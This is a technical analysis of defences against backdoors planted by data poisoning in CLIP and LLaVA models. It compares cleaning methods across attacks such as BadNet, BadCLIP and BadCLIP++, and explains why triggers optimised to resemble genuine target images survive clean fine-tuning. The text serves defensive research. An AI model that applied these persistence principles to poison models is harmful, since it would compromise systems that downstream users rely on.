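Larger encoders are not consistently harder to clean. PAR removed the backdoor completely from ViT-L/14, the largest of the OpenAI models, but left half of it in ViT-B/32. The complete removal also caused the largest drop in clean accuracy, 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for CleanCLIP on the same model. PAR used the same threshold for all three OpenAI encoders, so the larger drop suggests that the same settings disturbed ViT-L/14 more, which may partly explain why the backdoor disappeared.

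The ViT-L/14 experiment also differs from the others in ways besides encoder size. Singh and colleagues used 336×336-pixel images instead of 224×224 and a patch that covers 0.9% of the image instead of 0.5%. They also doubled the poisoning rate to 1% and trained on the poisoned data for eight epochs, because five did not bring the ASR above 95%. The comparison therefore can't isolate the encoder's effect.

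The ranking of the triggers changes with the encoder too. After CleanCLIP, the ASR on ResNet-50 was 61.8% for Blended-Stripes and 48.7% for Blended-Triangles. On ViT-B/32, it was 15.2% for the stripes and 91.4% for the triangles. This reversal is hard to reconcile with an explanation that depends only on which patterns survive AutoAugment, since the augmentations were the same for both encoders. A defender can't assume that the hardest trigger to remove from one encoder is also the hardest for another.

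A backdoor can seem mostly removed on ImageNet and still work on other datasets. After PAR on ViT-B/32, the triangles succeeded on 15.9% of ImageNet pictures but 91.5% of COCO pictures. Raising PAR's threshold to 2.3 only reduced the COCO figure to 89.2%.

For SigLIP, Singh and colleagues raised the threshold from 2.15 to 3.4 without searching for the best value. A distance of 3.4 means an average cosine of −0.7, so on average the new vectors have to point roughly opposite to the old ones. PAR and CleanCLIP then ended with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, but PAR's accuracy at retrieving COCO captions fell from 85.0% to 74.4%, while CleanCLIP's fell to 80.4%. PAR's results on SigLIP therefore look better if the defender only needs a classifier.

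### The amount of poison

Models trained on more poison are harder to clean. Bansal and colleagues poisoned CC3M models with 75, 300 and 1,500 BadNet pairs. After they cleaned the models with 100,000 pairs, the ASRs were 2.4%, 3.7% and 7.7%. Their model trained on only 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, had an ASR of 24.7% after cleaning.

Together with the test on 1.5 million pairs, these results cover poisoning rates from 0.0025% to 0.3%, and the ASR after cleaning rises with each increase in the rate. The rate is therefore a better predictor than the number of poisoned pairs, which was the same in the models that ended with ASRs of 7.7% and 24.7%. The differences are modest at the low end, however, where twenty times as many poisoned pairs in the same 3 million added only about five points.

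The poisoning rate had a larger effect on the striped patch. When Singh and colleagues halved their usual rate of 0.5%, the ASR after cleaning fell from 62.3% to 40% with CleanCLIP and from 42.4% to 19% with PAR. For PAR, halving the poisoning rate helped more than increasing the trusted set from 100,000 to 250,000 pairs. Even at 0.05%, or 200 poisoned pairs, the backdoor worked on 92% of triggered images before cleaning, so an attacker can use much less poison than in the standard tests. The 250,000 trusted pairs in those tests may be more than a defender needs against a lightly poisoned model, at least when the backdoor comes from a short round of fine-tuning.

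An attacker can also poison a model again after a defender has cleaned it. This might be a particular problem for PAR, which only pushes a model away from its current state. The original backdoored model is far from the cleaned one, so PAR could in principle push the model back to it. Singh and colleagues tested this with Blended-Stripes. After the second round of poisoning and cleaning, the ASR was 0.1%, so the old backdoor did not come back. But each round of cleaning lowered clean accuracy by about five points, and the model ended at 48.2%, ten points below where it started.

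The loss used in pretraining may also matter. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, found that fine-tuning on clean pairs with CleanCLIP's combination of losses was not effective on models pretrained with an objective they considered better. Most of the available pair counts come from models pretrained with the ordinary CLIP loss, so they may be too low for models pretrained with other losses.

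### The same pairs under different schedules

The learning rate controls how far each training update moves a model's weights. Singh and colleagues varied CleanCLIP's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs on the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch. They used the same 250,000 trusted pairs each time.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Approximate updates | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
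| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 5 | 4,900 | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 5 | 4,900 | 62.3% | 53.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 5 | 4,900 | 16.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 | 5 | 2,400 | 79.3% | 54.6% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 10 | 9,800 | 33.0% | 49.7% |

*The update counts are calculated from the other columns and treat the batch size as the total across all processors. If it is the size per processor, every count shrinks by the same factor.*

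Tripling the lowest learning rate removed most of a backdoor that had barely weakened at that rate, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. The 62.3% ASR in the comparisons with PAR comes from the middle setting, which Singh and colleagues chose because it lowered the ASR while keeping good accuracy. With the same data, a defender who could accept 49.8% clean accuracy would have found CleanCLIP fairly effective against stripes.

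The run with the highest learning rate and the ten-epoch run ended with almost the same clean accuracy, but their ASRs were 16.8% and 33.0%, respectively. If this difference is not due to chance, raising the learning rate removes more of the backdoor than training for longer, at about the same clean accuracy.

Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP removes the striped-patch backdoor only by moving the weights far from their poisoned values, and that its added loss term does little. They infer this because the ASR fell with a higher learning rate but not with a much higher weight on that term. Their conclusion seems right for the striped patch but doesn't extend to random patches, where CleanCLIP clearly did better than the CLIP loss alone in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

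PAR's results also depend on its learning-rate schedule. By default, the rate starts high, at 3 × 10⁻⁵, to help the model leave its poisoned state quickly, then falls to a tenth of that over the first half of training. Singh and colleagues tried CleanCLIP's schedule instead and described the effect as small, but the ASR on Blended-Stripes rose from 0.1% to 25.4%. Clean accuracy on that attack was 1.6 points higher. On BadNet-Stripes, the ASR rose from 42.4% to 51.5%. PAR still did better than CleanCLIP on the same schedule against both attacks.

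These settings are hard to choose without knowing the trigger. Singh and colleagues could tune each method on BadNet-Stripes because they had planted the backdoor and could measure its ASR. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. In CleanCLIP's sweep, every setting that removed more of the backdoor also lowered accuracy, so choosing the schedule with the best accuracy would leave the backdoor almost intact. Against BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger on the model under attack, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 40.1% with Singh and colleagues' tuned settings, whereas the BadCLIP paper reported 89.6% at nearly the same accuracy.

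### More examples or more updates?

If the schedule matters this much, the tests that vary the size of the trusted set may partly measure the schedule. With n pairs, a batch size of B and E epochs, the number of updates is

$$U = \frac{E \times n}{B}$$

PAR trains for ten epochs on ResNet-50 with a batch of 2,048 pairs, 512 on each of four processors. That gives about 1,220 updates with 250,000 pairs, 490 with 100,000 and 244 with 50,000. CleanCLIP, as Bansal and colleagues ran it, also trains for ten epochs but uses batches of 64, which gives about 15,600 updates with 100,000 pairs, 7,800 with 50,000 and 1,560 with 10,000.

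These counts assume that the size tests also ran for ten epochs. Neither group gives a separate schedule for them, but ten is the most natural reading because Bansal and colleagues describe it as their default and Singh and colleagues list it in PAR's settings for ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues did halve the epochs for ViT-L/14, where the batch was about half as large, to keep the number of updates similar. They would probably have mentioned a similar adjustment for the smaller trusted sets if they had made one.

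The smallest sets therefore provided both fewer different examples and fewer updates to the model. In CleanCLIP's size test, either or both of these could explain the forty-point drop in BadNet's ASR between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs.

CleanCLIP's schedule sweep comes closest to separating the effect of more updates from that of more pairs, because it varies the number of updates on the same pairs. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the striped backdoor's ASR was 79.3% after about 2,400 updates, 62.3% after 4,900 and 33.0% after 9,800. Four times as many updates thus lowered the ASR by 46 points, while five times as many pairs lowered it by 34 points in PAR's size test. More updates alone could plausibly produce a drop as large as PAR's, but the two methods differ, and CleanCLIP's sweep also changed the batch size, which changes how many wrong captions the CLIP loss compares with each image.

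Clean accuracy is weak evidence in the other direction. Extra updates lowered CleanCLIP's accuracy from 54.6% to 49.7%, whereas PAR's rose by four or five points when the trusted set grew to 250,000 pairs. This suggests that a larger and more varied set helps the model recover. But more updates might also explain the rise, because PAR spends the later part of its training on recovery and a run of only 244 updates leaves little time for it.

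A fairly small experiment could settle whether the shortage of updates or the shortage of examples explains the earlier result. PAR would train on 50,000 pairs for 50 epochs, with the batch size unchanged and the learning-rate schedule stretched to fit, to make the same 1,220 updates as in the standard run. If the ASR of BadNet-Stripes then fell from 76.8% to about 42%, the cause would be too few updates. If it stayed near 77%, the cause would be too few examples. The reverse test would use all 250,000 pairs for only two epochs, or 244 updates. Each setting would need several runs, because the ASR of this trigger varied by about six points between PAR runs with identical settings.

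The answer matters to a defender with a small trusted set, because extra epochs on 50,000 pairs take only more computing time, while another 200,000 pairs known to be clean may be impossible to find. The defender couldn't tell from clean accuracy alone whether the extra epochs had worked.

### CleanerCLIP and a trusted set of 500,000 pairs

In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) added a third loss term to CleanCLIP and used twice as many pairs. They took 500,000 pairs from CC3M, put triggers and false captions on 1,500 of them, and fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model on the result. They then cleaned the model with the same 500,000 pairs, without the poison. The trusted set therefore seems to include the originals of the poisoned pictures, which few defenders would have.

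Their new term uses more targeted caption changes than EDA does. In each epoch, the method picks a small number of pairs, usually 1,000, and writes two short versions of each pair's caption. The factual version keeps the main subject, verb and object. The counterfactual version replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns with words from a list of 3,000 that the group compiled using ChatGPT and the dictionary database WordNet. For "a brown dog chasing a red ball in the park", the factual version might be "brown dog chasing red ball" and the counterfactual one "brown kettle chasing red bridge".

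With I for the image vectors, P for the factual captions and C for the counterfactual ones, the image half of the term is essentially

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_i, P_i\rangle/t_p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\langle I_i, P_j\rangle/t_p)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\langle I_i, C_k\rangle/t_n)}$$

K is the number of chosen pairs, and the temperatures t_p and t_n are both 0.3. The loss falls when a picture moves closer to its factual caption and away from the counterfactual ones. Xun and colleagues argue that this weakens the link between a trigger and its target text, because a random swap can replace any word the attacker might have used. EDA, by contrast, mostly preserves a caption's meaning.

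| Attack | No cleaning | CLIP loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.3% | 62.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Blended | 68.7% | 40.5% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| SIG (a faint wave pattern) | 80.1% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | 91.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SSBA (a different trigger in each picture) | 50.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| BadCLIP | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 17.9% |

*ASR on ImageNet after cleaning with 500,000 CC3M pairs. Clean accuracy was 58–60% before cleaning and 51–56% afterwards.*

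The caption changes helped a lot against BadCLIP, for which Xun and colleagues altered 3,000 captions per epoch instead of 1,000. They helped less against the other attacks, where CleanCLIP had already removed most of the backdoor. They barely helped against Blended, which still put "banana" among the model's ten best guesses for 46.7% of triggered images after CleanerCLIP, compared with 48.0% after CleanCLIP.

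Xun and colleagues' 1.9% for CleanCLIP against BadNet is much lower than the 14.5% that Singh and colleagues got and the 17% that Bansal and colleagues reported for the same encoder with 250,000 pairs. Doubling the trusted set may have helped, but Xun and colleagues also used a different schedule. They trained with batches of 64 for ten epochs, or about 78,000 updates, at a learning rate 4.5 times as high as Bansal and colleagues used on this model. Their CleanCLIP model also lost almost seven points of clean accuracy, compared with 1.4 in Bansal and colleagues' run.

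Xun and colleagues report that altering only 50 captions per epoch sharply reduces BadNet's ASR after the first epoch. They describe the overhead as a few thousand additional samples, meaning the extra captions used on top of CleanCLIP's training on all 500,000 pairs. They varied the number of altered captions but not the size of the trusted set, so it is unclear whether the counterfactual captions would let a defender use fewer clean pairs.

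## Must the clean pairs resemble the data the model was poisoned with?

Xun and colleagues' trusted set was the poisoned set with the poisoned pairs removed. A few other experiments used clean pairs from a different dataset. On average, CleanCLIP weakened ordinary backdoors about as much as it did with pairs from the same dataset, but the models lost more clean accuracy. It is hard to tell how much of the extra loss comes from the change of dataset, because the main experiment also changed the training settings.

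### Two datasets that the clean pairs could resemble

The trusted set could resemble the pretraining data, from which the model learned to match pictures with captions, or the dataset in which the attacker hid the poisoned pairs. For the models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, both were CC3M. For OpenAI's model the two differ, because OpenAI pretrained it on data it has not released and researchers later added the backdoor with CC3M pairs.

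Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who designed the *BadCLIP* backdoor to survive cleaning, reason that a defender's clean data should closely mirror the original training data, because the model would otherwise lose too much accuracy. They then clean OpenAI's model with 100,000 pairs from CC3M, which they describe as similar to the pretraining data. Their poisoned pairs also came from CC3M, but how closely it resembles OpenAI's pretraining data is unknown.

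| Experiment | Pretraining data | Data that carried the poison | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M models, usual cleaning | CC3M | CC3M | CC3M |
| CC3M models, cross-source test | CC3M | CC3M | COCO or SBU Captions |
| OpenAI's model, usual cleaning | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | CC3M | CC3M |
| OpenAI's model, cross-source test | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | CC3M | SBU Captions |

Nearly all the pair counts in the earlier sections come from the two rows with the usual cleaning, so they are results for clean pairs from the same source as the poisoned data. Singh and colleagues kept their trusted pairs separate from the pairs they used for poisoning, so the two sets don't overlap, but they are still similar.

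In the CC3M models, the trusted pairs were probably even closer to the pretraining data. Bansal and colleagues describe them as a share of that data, which suggests that the model had already trained on them. A model that already fits its trusted pairs has a low loss on them, and a low loss usually produces small updates. This could be one reason why fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone barely changed those models' clean accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). If so, a close match between trusted and pretraining data preserves both the backdoor and the clean accuracy, but nobody has tested this directly.

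### Cleaning CC3M models with COCO or SBU Captions

To see whether clean pairs from other sources would work, Bansal and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to their four poisoned CC3M models with 100,000 pairs from either COCO or SBU Captions, a collection of one million captioned photographs. CC3M's captions are cleaned-up versions of the descriptions that websites attach to their images, while COCO's are plain descriptions that annotators wrote for the dataset, and SBU's are what people wrote about their own photographs when they posted them online.

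| Measure | No cleaning | CC3M pairs | COCO pairs | SBU pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, BadNet | 99.9% | 10.5% | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| ASR, Blended | 99.5% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| ASR, WaNet | 99.2% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| ASR, label-consistent | 83.6% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 0.04% |
| Average ASR | 95.5% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Average clean accuracy | 18.9% | 18.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |

*CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs from each source. The CC3M runs used different training settings from the other two.*

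The averages for the three sources are within three points of each other, but the results for individual attacks vary much more. BadNet's ASR was 29.3% after cleaning with COCO and 2.5% after cleaning with SBU, while Blended's was 0% with COCO and about 20% with SBU. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have no reason to prefer either source and might do best to mix them, which Bansal and colleagues did not try.

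In this table, SBU worked better against the two attacks that use a patch, and COCO against the two that alter the whole image. Each combination was run only once, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

### Did the new source lower clean accuracy?

Clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points with COCO and with SBU, a fifth of the model's original 18.9%, compared with about 0.4 points with CC3M. Bansal and colleagues call this decline minor and attribute it to a possible mismatch between CC3M and the new datasets. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the training settings changed along with the dataset.

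The CC3M runs used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The COCO and SBU runs used 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is fifty times as high and the same starting rate Bansal and colleagues had used to train the models from scratch. They also raised λ₂, the weight on CleanCLIP's added term, from 1 to 8. The number of epochs is unclear because they give it as ten in one place and five in another.

The heavier weight alone is unlikely to be the cause, since it hardly changed clean accuracy on CC3M pairs at the lower learning rate. It might do more harm at a learning rate fifty times as high, but no run tested the two changes separately.

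The learning rate is a much more likely cause. In Singh and colleagues' schedule sweep on OpenAI's model, tripling it lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points with the same trusted data. The two models are too different for a direct comparison, but a fiftyfold increase could clearly lower accuracy by a few points whatever the source of the pairs.

The accuracy figures also suggest that the loss of clean accuracy came from a shared setting rather than a mismatch with CC3M. COCO and SBU captions differ considerably, so a mismatch would probably lower accuracy more for one than for the other, yet clean accuracy ended between 14.9% and 15.4% in all eight runs. This is not conclusive, because two different mismatches could happen to lower accuracy by the same amount.

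One more run per attack, using 100,000 CC3M pairs at the higher learning rate and weight, would have shown whether the settings or the datasets caused the loss in accuracy. The settings would explain it if accuracy had again ended at about 15%, and the datasets would if accuracy had stayed near 18%.

The same confound affects the ASRs. A higher learning rate tends to remove more of a backdoor, so the low averages for COCO and SBU may be partly due to the aggressive settings. Bansal and colleagues present these settings as the ones that gave their best outcomes, which implies that others did worse. The results therefore show that CleanCLIP can remove most of a backdoor with pairs from another source, given a suitable schedule, but not that a defender can swap the dataset without changing the other settings.

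### The same test on OpenAI's model

Liang and colleagues made the more direct comparison. They poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model with 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger, and then ran CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs from either CC3M or SBU.

| Attack | No cleaning | ASR, CC3M pairs | ASR, SBU pairs | CA, CC3M pairs | CA, SBU pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.3% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 53.7% | 49.7% |
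| Blended | 97.7% | 18.4% | 28.5% | 54.3% | 49.4% |
| SIG | 80.4% | 21.7% | 5.9% | 53.7% | 48.9% |
| SSBA | 50.3% | 4.1% | 10.6% | 54.1% | 50.3% |
| TrojVQA | 98.2% | 44.3% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 50.6% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 54.0% | 49.5% |

*Clean accuracy before cleaning was between 58.5% and 59.6%. TrojVQA is an attack that its developers designed for models that answer questions about pictures.*

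Excluding BadCLIP, the average ASR was 21.1% with CC3M pairs and 20.9% with SBU pairs, so using clean pairs from the same source as the poisoned data gave no advantage on average. The ASR for individual attacks again shifted in both directions, by five to sixteen points.

Some of this movement may be more than chance. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, replacing CC3M with SBU lowered BadNet's ASR by 8 points and raised Blended's by about 12. Here the same replacement lowered BadNet's by nearly 7 points and raised Blended's by 10. Such similar results from two different models suggest that SBU pairs are better against a random patch and worse against faint noise. The wider pattern from the CC3M models does not hold, however, because SBU also did better against SIG, whose trigger covers the whole picture, and slightly worse against TrojVQA. Neither group explains the differences.

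Clean accuracy was about 4.3 points lower with SBU than with CC3M. If Liang and colleagues used the same schedule for both, the data caused the extra loss, and Bansal and colleagues were at least partly right. In that case, SBU may be too unlike the data the model was trained on, or it may be worse for preserving ImageNet accuracy whatever data the model was trained on.

To separate these explanations, an experiment could poison one copy of OpenAI's model with CC3M pairs and another with SBU pairs, then clean each copy with each source separately. If likeness to the poisoned data matters, each copy should do best when cleaned with the source it was poisoned with. If SBU is just a weaker dataset, both copies should lose more accuracy with it. In the published tests on this model, the poisoned data always comes from CC3M, so those tests can't separate the effect of matching the poisoned data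 from the effect of CC3M's general quality.

### Why BadCLIP survives a change of source

Cleaning with either dataset barely affected BadCLIP. Its design exploits how close the encoder places triggered images to genuine images of the target class, which matters more than the choice of dataset.

In an ordinary attack, the trigger is unrelated to the target until the poisoned pairs link them. Cleaning retrains the model on trusted pairs that match dogs with captions about dogs. Nothing in those pairs supports the link between static and bananas, so the link can fade.

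BadCLIP looks for a trigger that makes the clean model place images close to real pictures of bananas and captions about them. Poisoning then needs to change the weights only slightly, because the triggered images already lie near the target. When the defender fine-tunes on clean pairs, any real banana pictures among them strengthen the region that the triggered images occupy. To remove the backdoor, fine-tuning would have to change how the model represents bananas, and training on clean pairs does not push the model to do that.

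Liang and colleagues put the idea in Bayesian terms. The weights of a cleaned model reflect both the poisoned set and the trusted set. The trusted set overrides the poison only where the two conflict, so an attacker who reduces the conflict leaves little for cleaning to correct. The attacker can do this without seeing the trusted set, because pictures of a banana look much the same in any collection.

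Liang and colleagues' tests of the separate parts of the design support this. A trigger optimised only for closeness to real banana images kept an ASR of 65.2% after CleanCLIP. One optimised only for closeness to banana captions kept 74.5%, and one optimised for both kept 87.6%. TrojVQA, the strongest older attack they tested, kept 44.3%.

Cleaning with SBU pairs instead of CC3M pairs lowered BadCLIP's ASR only from 89.6% to 87.2%, a difference too small to suggest that similarity between the datasets protected the attack. The cleaning procedure matters far more, since Singh and colleagues' tuned schedule and Xun and colleagues' altered captions both removed much more of BadCLIP with CC3M pairs alone. A defender facing this attack would gain more from a better method or schedule than from using a different source of trusted data.

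### BadCLIP++ after cleaning with COCO and SBU

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, extended the attack and tested it after CleanCLIP with pairs from COCO and from SBU. They measured retrieval, in which the model ranks a collection's entries by how well they match a query. R@1 and R@10 are the shares of clean queries whose correct match ranks first or in the top ten. ASR@1 and ASR@10 are the shares of triggered queries for which the attacker's target ranks first or in the top ten. These figures can't be compared with ASRs on ImageNet, where the model chooses among 1,000 class names.

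| Attack | COCO: R@1 | COCO: ASR@1 | COCO: ASR@10 | SBU: R@1 | SBU: ASR@1 | SBU: ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Blended | 39.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| TrojVQA | 39.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 35.8% | 1.4% | 14.9% |
| BadCLIP | 39.7% | 58.9% | 95.9% | 36.2% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 39.0% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 36.3% | 99.98% | 100% |

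*Retrieval after CleanCLIP. A model without a backdoor reached an R@1 of 41.0% with COCO and 37.6% with SBU.*

After cleaning with either source, the older attacks almost never put the target first, but both versions of BadCLIP usually did. The original BadCLIP put the target first for 59% of triggered queries after cleaning with COCO, compared with 98.5% after cleaning with SBU. But even with COCO, the target was among the first ten results for 96% of triggered queries, so a user who looks at a page of search results would see little improvement.

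These results don't establish that COCO pairs clean better than SBU pairs. Liang and colleagues seem to have tested retrieval for each cleaned model on the collection its trusted pairs came from, so the difference between 59% and 98.5% may come partly from the test queries and captions. The comparison also omits the models before cleaning and models cleaned with CC3M pairs. It therefore shows that BadCLIP++ survives cleaning with pairs from two other sources, but not whether pairs from the same source as the poisoned data would have done better or worse.

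Their zero-shot tests on ImageNet suggest it would have made no difference. BadCLIP++ kept an ASR of 99.99% after ordinary fine-tuning, 99.98% after CleanCLIP and 96.3% after CleanerCLIP, all apparently with clean pairs from CC3M. The figures for the older attacks in the same comparison are less useful. Those for BadNet and Blended after fine-tuning and CleanCLIP match those in the 2024 paper exactly, so they add no independent evidence. The SIG figures look like a copying error, because the ASR listed after ordinary fine-tuning, 80.38%, is the 2024 figure for the model with no cleaning.

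BadCLIP++ also comes with a mathematical argument for why clean data may fail to remove a backdoor. Suppose that the defender takes one small training step on clean data. Let g_ft be the gradient of the loss on the clean data, and g_bd the gradient of the loss on triggered images paired with the attacker's target. Liang and colleagues show that the change in the backdoor loss satisfies

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \le -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}}, g_{\text{ft}}\rangle + \frac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$$

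where η is the learning rate and κ limits how sharply the backdoor loss can curve. A low backdoor loss means that the trigger works well. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the first term is negative. A small enough step on clean data then lowers the backdoor loss, or at least doesn't raise it.

For example, if both gradients have length 1, their inner product is 0.2 and κ is 10, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a bound of −0.002 + 0.0005. This is negative, so the step can't weaken the backdoor. A learning rate of 0.1 gives −0.02 + 0.05, which is positive, so the guarantee no longer holds. In this example, it holds for learning rates up to 0.04.

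The argument depends on two conditions. First, the gradients must agree, which is the formal equivalent of the triggered images resembling genuine images of the target. Trusted data that pulled the model in another direction would break this agreement, but the COCO and SBU results suggest that real photographs with accurate captions don't do so often enough to help. Second, the model must stay close to its poisoned weights, because the agreement holds only in a small region around them. A defender can control this condition more easily. PAR works by moving the model out of that region, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but PAR was not among the nineteen defences in the BadCLIP++ tests.

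In its full form, BadCLIP++ also requires the attacker to control training, because part of its persistence comes from extra terms in the training loss. That fits someone who uploads a tampered checkpoint better than someone who plants a few pairs on the web.

### A mismatch test on models that generate text

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most systematic test of mismatched clean data, but its experiments are mainly on LLaVA-1.5, not on CLIP alone. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about pictures by passing the output of a CLIP image encoder through a small adapter to a language model. In the main experiments, the backdoor is in the adapter and makes the model write a fixed phrase whenever a picture contains the trigger.

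Their method, OrthoPurify, uses clean data differently from CleanCLIP. The defender needs the original weights from before the suspect fine-tuning as well as the suspect weights, and subtracts one from the other to get the suspect update, ΔW. The defender then trains a copy of the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps to see which way honest training moves them. Most of the main directions in the two updates agree, but the suspect update has a few that differ by a large angle, more than 50° by default. OrthoPurify collects these in a matrix D and removes them:

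$$W_{\text{purified}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}$$

The clean examples therefore serve only as a guide to the normal directions, and never have to overwrite the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues kept the backdoored models the same and varied the clean examples. The attacker had used COCO pictures and captions. The defender tried COCO, Flickr30k (another collection of captioned photographs), COCO with its captions shortened from an average of 10.3 words to 4.3, and VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures with answers of one to three words. The researchers measured usefulness with CIDEr, which scores how closely generated captions match human ones (higher is better).

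| Clean examples | CIDEr, BadNet | CIDEr, TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|
| None (before cleaning) | 121.5 | 107.7 |
| COCO, same as the attacker's | 125.9 | 130.1 |
| Flickr30k, other pictures | 111.8 | 122.4 |
| COCO with short captions | 112.0 | 121.2 |
| VQAv2, another task | 119.3 | 108.6 |

*TrojVLM inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption.*

The ASR was 0.0% after cleaning in all eight cases. Mismatched examples affected only caption quality, which was 7 to 21 points lower than with matched examples. Similarly, in the CLIP experiment with SBU pairs, the average ASR stayed the same but accuracy dropped.

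The mismatch is milder than it appears in the table, though, because VQAv2 takes its photographs from COCO, so only Flickr30k has new pictures. The method's theory also assumes that honest training data come from the same distribution, so the mismatched results have only experimental support, from tests with two attacks and one model.

There are better reasons not to carry the result over to CleanCLIP or PAR. Those methods use the trusted pairs to keep images and captions matched through thousands of updates, so poorly chosen pairs have far more opportunity to do damage. OrthoPurify also requires the original weights, which exist for a tampered copy of OpenAI's model but not for a model that learned its backdoor during pretraining. Yang and colleagues tried OrthoPurify on one CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 with a BadNet backdoor. The ASR fell from 95.3% to 0% on ImageNet, and accuracy stayed at about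 71%. However, they ran all the mismatch tests on LLaVA.

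## Can labelled images from the user's own task replace image-caption pairs?

Many people who download a CLIP model want it for one task, such as sorting pet photos by breed, and may already have labelled images for it. For that task, labelled images can replace image-caption pairs. In published tests, cleaning with 16,000 labelled images reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 3% for every attack tried, including BadCLIP, which CleanCLIP had mostly failed to remove with 250,000 pairs. But these results depend on how much of the model the defender changes, and some of the methods leave the poisoned image encoder unchanged.

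### Fine-tuning the image encoder on class labels

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoders of their poisoned CC3M models on labelled photographs from ImageNet's training set, with the same number of images for each class. This training uses no captions. For each image i, the model produces a score z for each of the 1,000 classes, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{c=1}^{1000}\exp(z_{i,c})}$$

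Here y_i is the correct class. The formula resembles the image half of the CLIP loss, but the wrong answers are the other 999 classes instead of the other captions in the batch.

| Labelled images | Images per class | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot, before cleaning) | 0 | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0% | 21.9% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0% | 41.0% |

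*Averages over BadNet, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack. The one ASR above zero after fine-tuning was 0.17%, for the label-consistent attack with 50,000 images.*

With labelled images, the smallest trusted set already removed the backdoor, and adding more images only raised clean accuracy (CA). In CleanCLIP's size test, by contrast, more image-caption pairs weakened the backdoor but hardly changed CA. The amount of poison made little difference when fine-tuning on labelled images. For BadNet, the ASR after fine-tuning on 50,000 images stayed below 0.3% whether the model had seen 75 or 1,500 poisoned pairs, and whether it had trained on 500,000 pairs or 3 million.

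Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder loses what it learned in pretraining, even when the labelled set is small. Consistent with this, the model classified ImageNet less accurately after fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled images than it had without any labels.

The training schedule may explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate they used for CleanCLIP on the same models, and higher rates generally remove more of a backdoor. If the 5,000-image run also lasted ten epochs, it made only about 780 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 500 of them. They didn't try a lower rate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the labels or the large weight changes removed the backdoor.

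This kind of fine-tuning also does nothing to preserve the alignment between image and text vectors that sets CLIP apart from an ordinary classifier. It changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, and no term in the loss keeps their vectors aligned. The fine-tuned model can sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but nobody has checked whether it can still match a picture to an arbitrary caption such as "a red bicycle against a wall". The 41% accuracy is therefore not a straightforward improvement on 18.9%, which the model reached without any labels, using a method that would also work for a different list of classes.

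### A linear classifier on the frozen encoder

Many people use CLIP by keeping the encoder fixed and training a single layer of weights that turns its image vectors into class scores, which takes less compute than fine-tuning the whole encoder. Bansal and colleagues did this with clean ImageNet images on a model poisoned with BadNet, and the classifier assigned 89.8% of triggered images to the attacker's class. When they cleaned the encoder with CleanCLIP before training the classifier, that rate was 3.7%. Clean accuracy was about 40% in both cases, roughly what fine-tuning the whole encoder on 50,000 images had achieved.

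The new layer's training data contained neither the trigger nor any poisoned captions, so the backdoor must have come from the encoder. Supervised fine-tuning therefore can't owe its success only to replacing the captions with class scores, since that doesn't break the link to "banana". At least in these models, the encoder has to change.

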